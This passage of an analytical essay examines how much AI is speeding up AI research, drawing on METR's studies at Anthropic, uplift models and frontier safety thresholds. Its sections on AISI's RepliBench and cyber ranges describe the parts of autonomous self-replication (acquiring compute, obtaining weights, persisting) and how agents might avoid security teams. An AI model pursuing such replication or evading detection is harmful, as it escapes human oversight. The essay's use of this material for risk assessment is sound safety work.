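Kwa started with the first possibility and a standard economic formula, in which output is

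code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa calls this multiplier researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.8 means AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.8 times as fast at everything.

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 if code and other work must be used in a fixed ratio, 1 in the formula above, and higher if code is a good replacement. The table shows the model's results when coding took half of researchers' time before AI and code output has risen eightfold.

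| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers produce eight times as much of it only if coding has become extremely fast, which also leaves them plenty of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase. Kwa considers the top row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

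All four figures exceed the twofold limit from Amdahl's law, but they depend on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle estimate of 1.8 gives about 4.4-fold, which lowers the uplift to 2.1. If half of the remaining code were also worthless, the uplift would be 1.5.

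Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree. One suggested that the increase in real code might be closer to 2.5-fold, which would give an uplift of only 1.6. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with other tasks, so the true uplift could be higher. The twofold limit may have held at Anthropic, but only if much of the new code was padding.

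### Computing power for experiments

Researchers who work 2.8 times as fast don't make AI progress 2.8 times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. To allow for this, Kwa cites a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up in progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Here labour and computing power are both multiples of what the company would have had without AI's help. With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.5, which Kwa thought might arrive within a year or so.

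The AI Futures Project takes METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by October. Under this rule, that speedup corresponds to an uplift of about 2.6. This is close to Kwa's figure, although his data come from an earlier quarter and both estimates are very uncertain.

Greenblatt's rule has no ceiling, so enough labour could speed up progress by any amount. People who expect computing power to be the bottleneck dispute this. A thousand brilliant researchers who share one computer would mostly wait for their turn. The same measure of substitution, σ, can express the disagreement. If L is the factor by which AI multiplies research labour, and r is (σ − 1)/σ, progress speeds up by

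(0.55 Lʳ + 0.45)^(1/r)

When σ is 1, this becomes Greenblatt's rule. When σ is below 1, the speed-up has a limit, however much labour is added.

| σ between labour and computing power | 3 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 12.6 | None |
| 0.67 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If AI has roughly tripled research labour, a speed-up of about 1.7 is evidence against the bottom row but doesn't distinguish between the other three. In one of those three, progress could never go much more than twice as fast without more computing power, while in another it could go more than 12 times as fast.

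Tom Davidson's view changed in this direction within a week. On 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubling of progress at Anthropic ruled out the strong bottleneck views of some economists. Six days later, Davidson wrote only that it "counts against the most extreme bottleneck view", the view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Anthropic's progress had sped up although growth in its training compute had not. But this doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, which is that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

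Davidson also says that many advances may depend on scale. Some methods may work only in very large training runs, in which case small experiments would never reveal them. Researchers would then have to wait for bigger computers, no matter how well they reasoned. METR did not find a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, which Davidson counts as slight evidence against such a dependence on scale, but METR was not confident.

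Better reasoning can produce more useful results from the same computing power. If bugs ruin a third of a company's experiments, catching every bug beforehand would give it 1.5 times as many useful results. A model could also stop a hopeless run early, or notice that an old experiment makes a new one unnecessary. These gains depend partly on reasoning depth, because a model has to follow a long chain of code and settings to find a fault before a run starts. But once every run is useful, further gains have to come from choosing better experiments or learning more from each.

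### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Outside AI, a larger share of experiments takes place in the physical world. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) combined records of how people use Google's Gemini with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

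One would expect such a backlog if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test ten. If AI raises the first number to 12 and leaves the second unchanged, the laboratory has 24 untested hypotheses after a year but gets no more results than before. The modest time savings in the survey would be enough to cause this, since someone who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week can do about 1.2 times as much work.

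The scientists also reported spending a lot of time checking what AI produced. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of more than half a million messages that scientists sent to ChatGPT, found that they asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Better models would make some of this checking unnecessary. If step reliability rose far enough, scientists could accept an analysis without redoing parts of it, as they accept a calculator's output. But a hypothesis about a drug would still need a test, even if every inference behind it were correct.

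A growing backlog doesn't prove that testing is the binding constraint. Ideas may have become so easy to generate that scientists now keep ones they would once have discarded, and a longer list of poor hypotheses does a laboratory little harm. A longer list can even help if researchers, or their models, can tell which entries are most promising. The survey also relies on scientists' accounts of their own work.

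Existing data can sometimes replace new experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as expensive and slow, but finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already have good data, such as structural biology and materials science. Researchers in those fields have already done much of the interaction with the world through thousands of experiments. A model can learn from their results, but new fields lack such records.

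The survey is weaker evidence about the automation of AI research, because AI experiments run on computers, and a model can start them, monitor them and read the results without a laboratory. The delays come from limited computing power and the length of each run. Unlike biologists, who can't pay to make cells work faster, AI companies can shorten these delays by buying more machines.

### The parts of autonomous replication

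Autonomous replication depends on other people even more than research does, because an AI system would need things that belong to others, some of whom would try to stop it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) split the capability into parts to test them separately in *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025). Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto new machines, and persisting there.

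The researchers tested five leading models of the time and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself. But the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on many of the component tasks. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks.

| Part | Results in 2025 | What probably limited the models |
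|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing power | Could set up rented servers, but struggled with identity checks | Decisions by other people, and money |
| Obtaining model weights | Succeeded against simple security | Defences |
| Copying | Succeeded at basic versions | Little in the simple cases |
| Persisting | Struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably | Long chains of engineering work |

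Only the last row looks mainly like a failure of long reasoning. A lasting installation has many interdependent parts, and a small early mistake may stop the whole installation days later. If that explanation is right, newer models should be much better at persisting, because METR's 50% time horizon has grown about 40-fold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When a provider asks for proof of a person's identity, an AI system has no true evidence to give, however carefully it reasons. Providers can also make identity checks stricter as models improve, whereas the steps of a software task stay the same. But these checks only hold back replication if nearly all providers use them, and they fail if a person chooses to help. Black, Stickland and colleagues warned that human assistance might supply the missing parts, although a system that relied on it would not be replicating autonomously.

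Money is a separate limit. Suppose a copy costs $50 a day to run. If it earns $40 a day, it will shut down when its savings run out. If it earns $60, it saves $10 a day and needs 100 days to pay for another copy that costs $1,000 to set up. How much a copy earns depends partly on how well it can do paid work, which may require deep reasoning, and partly on whether anyone is willing to pay an unknown seller.

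AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the best models' success rate on its replication tasks at about 60% in 2025, up from about 5% in 2023. A system with a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the four parts would complete the whole sequence about 13% of the time. The real chance could be higher or lower, because the parts are not equally hard and a model that is good at one may well be good at the others.

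A closed test also lets a model fail without consequences. If a model has a 7% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Outside the test, a provider may close an account after one failed check, and an intruder who trips an alarm may not get a second try. With only one attempt, the same model's chance of success could fall from about 50% to 7%, even though its reasoning is no worse.

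Interaction with the world is harder to separate from depth than the argument suggests, because opponents take away the chance to repair errors. A system that faces them needs much higher reliability at each step to complete a task of the same length. An agent that makes an error at 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors would complete a 200-step task 82% of the time, compared with 13% if every error were final. Greater depth would help a system deal with opponents, though not with obstacles such as lacking a passport.

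### A long operation that succeeded

AISI's latest cybersecurity results show how well models can do when feedback is fast and nobody actively opposes them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a cyber range, AISI's term for a simulated company network, with no deliberately planted way in. No model had completed an earlier range, which represented a small and weakly defended network, until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

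GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the new range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and a technical problem unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
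| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These operations were long, and no person helped. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the range, so its true success rate there is unlikely to be below 78%, at 95% confidence. If a run had 1,000 dependent steps, even a 78% success rate would require no more than about one uncorrected error per 4,000 steps.

The models also had to interact with their surroundings throughout. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's finding that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned across systems. Scientists work in much the same way, but a computer network responds within seconds, and a failed experiment on this one had almost no consequences. Whether the need to experiment holds a model back therefore depends on how long each answer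 takes, how serious the consequences of failure are, and whether anyone else has to give permission.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support the same conclusion. All three models faced the same network, so the difference between failing every run and completing every run came from the models. On this range, the older model was limited by the lack of something the newer ones had. That may have been reasoning depth, but the models also had to do original security research, so knowledge or skill could explain the difference.

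The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. An error in the network's setup gave the models better access at the start than AISI intended, which let them skip some of the early work. The network was small, had no real users and lacked some of the latest security updates. The models also had a narrow goal, whereas a real attacker might also need to stay hidden for months.

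The lack of a security team matters most for the argument about interaction. AISI's earlier ranges also had no active defenders, and AISI noted that they imposed no penalty for setting off alerts. If a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, an operation as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would escape notice 45% of the time, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's only 11% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster model, would therefore be about four times as likely to succeed on a defended network, even though the two look equally good on an undefended one.

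An agent that tried to avoid notice might have to work more slowly, which would give defenders more time. It might also give up some of the trial and error that helped it succeed. But AISI expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve these results. Repeating the test on the same network with a security team on duty would show how much of the success depended on having no opponent.

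## How depth and its rivals enter safety thresholds

One OpenAI model failed every run on AISI's hardened network, and its successors succeeded in every run they completed. A company that waited for proof before preparing would have had only the time between two releases to do so. Such surprises matter more to people who manage risks than to people who forecast dates. A forecaster who predicts 2029 is equally wrong if the answer is 2027 or 2031, but anyone who needs monitoring and security in place by then is far worse off if it is 2027.

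### The cost of a late warning

Suppose there is a 10% chance that models will gain a dangerous capability within six months. Preparing takes the full six months and costs 1 unit. If the capability arrives and nobody has prepared, the harm is L units. An early indicator gives a warning 70% of the time when the capability is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't. It therefore gives a warning in 34% of cases, and about four in five of those warnings are false.

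The expected loss is 0.1L from never preparing, 1 from always preparing, and 0.34 + 0.03L from preparing only after a warning. In the last case, 0.34 comes from the preparations and 0.03L from the cases the indicator misses. All the numbers in the table are hypothetical.

| Cost of being unprepared (L) | Never prepare | Always prepare | Prepare only after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
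| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.84 |

If L is 10, acting on the warnings cuts the expected loss by more than a third, even though most of them are false. Following the indicator is the best policy when L is between about 5 and 22. Below that range, the harm is too small to justify preparing even after a warning. Above it, even the 4.5% chance that remains without a warning justifies preparing, so the best policy is to prepare in every case. Catastrophic stakes are therefore more a reason to prepare now than to watch an imperfect indicator.

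A perfect test that gave its result only when the capability arrived would save nothing in this example, because preparing takes six months.

The argument also assumes that false alarms do little harm. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A false alarm that led to such a pause could therefore increase the risk. Better logging of what AI agents do inside a company doesn't have this drawback, so an early signal too weak to justify a pause can still justify logging.

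### What the frameworks measure

Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five). The second is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in its best earlier stretch of at least three model generations. For the second condition, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration. This version of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

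Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute normally grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

The other two leading American developers have similar thresholds. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies revise these documents, so the wording may have changed since.

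| Company | Speed or productivity | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI | "High": equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "Critical": a superhuman research-scientist agent |
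| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

None of these thresholds is based on task length or reasoning depth. OpenAI comes closest, because it lists long-range autonomy as a research area, but it set no threshold for it. Long-range autonomy here means carrying out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI also calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one, although a company with such an agent has already automated most of its research.

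Anthropic once used task length as a checkpoint on the way to its research threshold. Under its 2024 policy, a model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In 2025, Anthropic also had a separate threshold for automating entry-level research, but the current policy no longer includes it.

The old checkpoint would have given enough warning to start building a logging system. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of just over two hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the acceleration threshold by mid-July 2026, 5 to 11 months later. However, one crossing isn't enough to establish a usual lead time, and a model that succeeds half the time arguably can't do "a wide range" of tasks.

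Thresholds based on outcomes are useful because nobody has to settle which constraint binds first. A doubling of progress counts whether it came from longer chains of reasoning, better knowledge or cheaper experiments. Anthropic's two conditions differ in how much they require. Models that replaced every researcher would need judgment as well as depth, whereas progress could double while people still made all the important choices.

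Safety assessments now use task length mainly as evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test it on five tasks. To judge whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, METR relied mainly on difficult long-horizon tasks. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments, so METR did not consider depth alone. METR did not try to determine whether the model met any specific threshold.

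### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

In May 2026 METR published a critical review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from the model automating research in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence did not support it. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field.

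Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The company's other evidence included internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of what the case relied on was not public.

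METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It recommended that the company report evidence that would be a better leading indicator.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August applied an updated threshold and again rated the risk from automated research as low. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to detect further gains. Scores on these tests were the measurements most likely to change before the pace of research did, so Anthropic lost a useful early signal just as it approached its threshold.

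Anthropic's public report made the threshold seem further away than its private report did. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using one leading indicator from the private report.

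In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

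Anthropic changed its position within days. In a securities filing on 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold itself. The two statements can both be true because the policy lets the company count progress it expects.

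Zinner traced how the risk warnings changed between versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In early November, it added that this had already happened. The company explained that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

Anthropic therefore based its decision partly on a forecast. Outsiders can't check that forecast because the filing did not include the names of the future models or the size or timing of the expected acceleration.

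### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about the pace of research comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the company's unreleased models.

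Most but not all of the team accepted the estimate that progress has doubled. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. The public evidence for it is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, but the result depends on how one analyses it.

| Analysis of AECI | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
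| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |

Brinsa notes that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

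Even a direct measurement of the outcome can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of 2, because the threshold lies well inside the range from 1.1 to 2.9. An early indicator doesn't have to be very accurate to be as informative as that measurement.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

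Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, so readers have to take much of this on trust. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster.

The estimate also shows how late a trend in scores reveals a change. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and each model's score has a margin of error of 5 points, as GPT-5 Pro's does on the ECI. If the rate doubles, scores are only 2.5 points above the old trend after three months and 5 points after six, so a single model would not stand out for half a year. Several models together would reveal the change sooner, but only after the research that produced them had ended.

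Outsiders have to wait even longer. Mowshowitz points out that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Cotra argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. If AI doubles overall progress while computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Under a rule like Greenblatt's, but with equal weight on labour and computing power for experiments, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner when progress is faster, so Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about tenfold.

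In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated the multiplier for how much AI helps each researcher at about 12 on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Kwa's central estimate, for an earlier quarter, was about 2.5. A forecaster could accept that progress has doubled and still be unsure by a factor of four how much AI helps each researcher.

### A trial of uplift on a fixed task

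Experiments can measure uplift more directly than surveys, but they have become harder to run. METR's second trial of developers' productivity compared work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. It could not reliably measure time spent on each task when developers ran several agents at once.

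METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by letting everyone use AI. Two METR researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose).

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design counts only the time a person is working, so it can handle agents that run in the background.

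The result compares two models, so it does not measure the speedup over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 doubled their speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. The task also has a clear numerical score, which favours AI. The difference might be much smaller for a task like choosing which script deserves the effort.

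Timeline forecasters could not work out how to convert time horizons into research speed, and a series of such trials would help. If METR measured the horizons of both models and repeated the trial with each new generation, forecasters could see how much uplift each doubling of the horizon brings. The first comparison gives only one data point, for one kind of task.

### What is left for a leading indicator

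METR's investigation and the uplift trial both measure research automation as it happens. If progress at Anthropic has already doubled, forecasters no longer need time horizons to predict it. But Anthropic's other condition, models that could replace its whole research staff, has not yet been met. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early "signs of life".

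Tests of long, unaided work could help forecasters anticipate that change if models mainly lack the ability to keep a project going. If models mainly lack judgment, time horizons on verifiable tasks would rise too early to be a reliable signal, and forecasters would do better to track performance on tasks such as designing evaluations.

Outsiders also need an early signal for other companies, because few companies will let them conduct an eleven-week study. Anyone with access to a model can test it on long tasks without knowing how its developer works. The pace of research at a company also doesn't show whether a model can copy itself to rented servers or break into a defended network, so those risks need separate tests.

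Measurements could also be used in slowing down development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a company could finish such a test during the 14-day wait, but a trend in the pace of progress would take months to appear.

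Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in a December 2026 essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, why computing power is a poor substitute for such tests. Better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to define a frontier model, but most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer. Public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but a rule based on training compute alone would miss some frontier models.

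That strengthens the case for measuring capability, but not for measuring depth in particular. A general capability score would also reflect better algorithms, and there is not yet evidence that time horizons predict more than such scores do. Whichever test a company chooses should measure results. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so counting written steps would understate their depth.

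Anthropic's policy says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the same protections. A company could use time horizons this way, for example by logging all its agents' work once models reach an 80% horizon of one working week and requiring an outside review at one month. At the latest pace METR reports, models would reach a one-month horizon about seven and a half months after a one-week horizon. If the one-week threshold turned out to be two doublings too low, the company would have started logging about seven months earlier than necessary.
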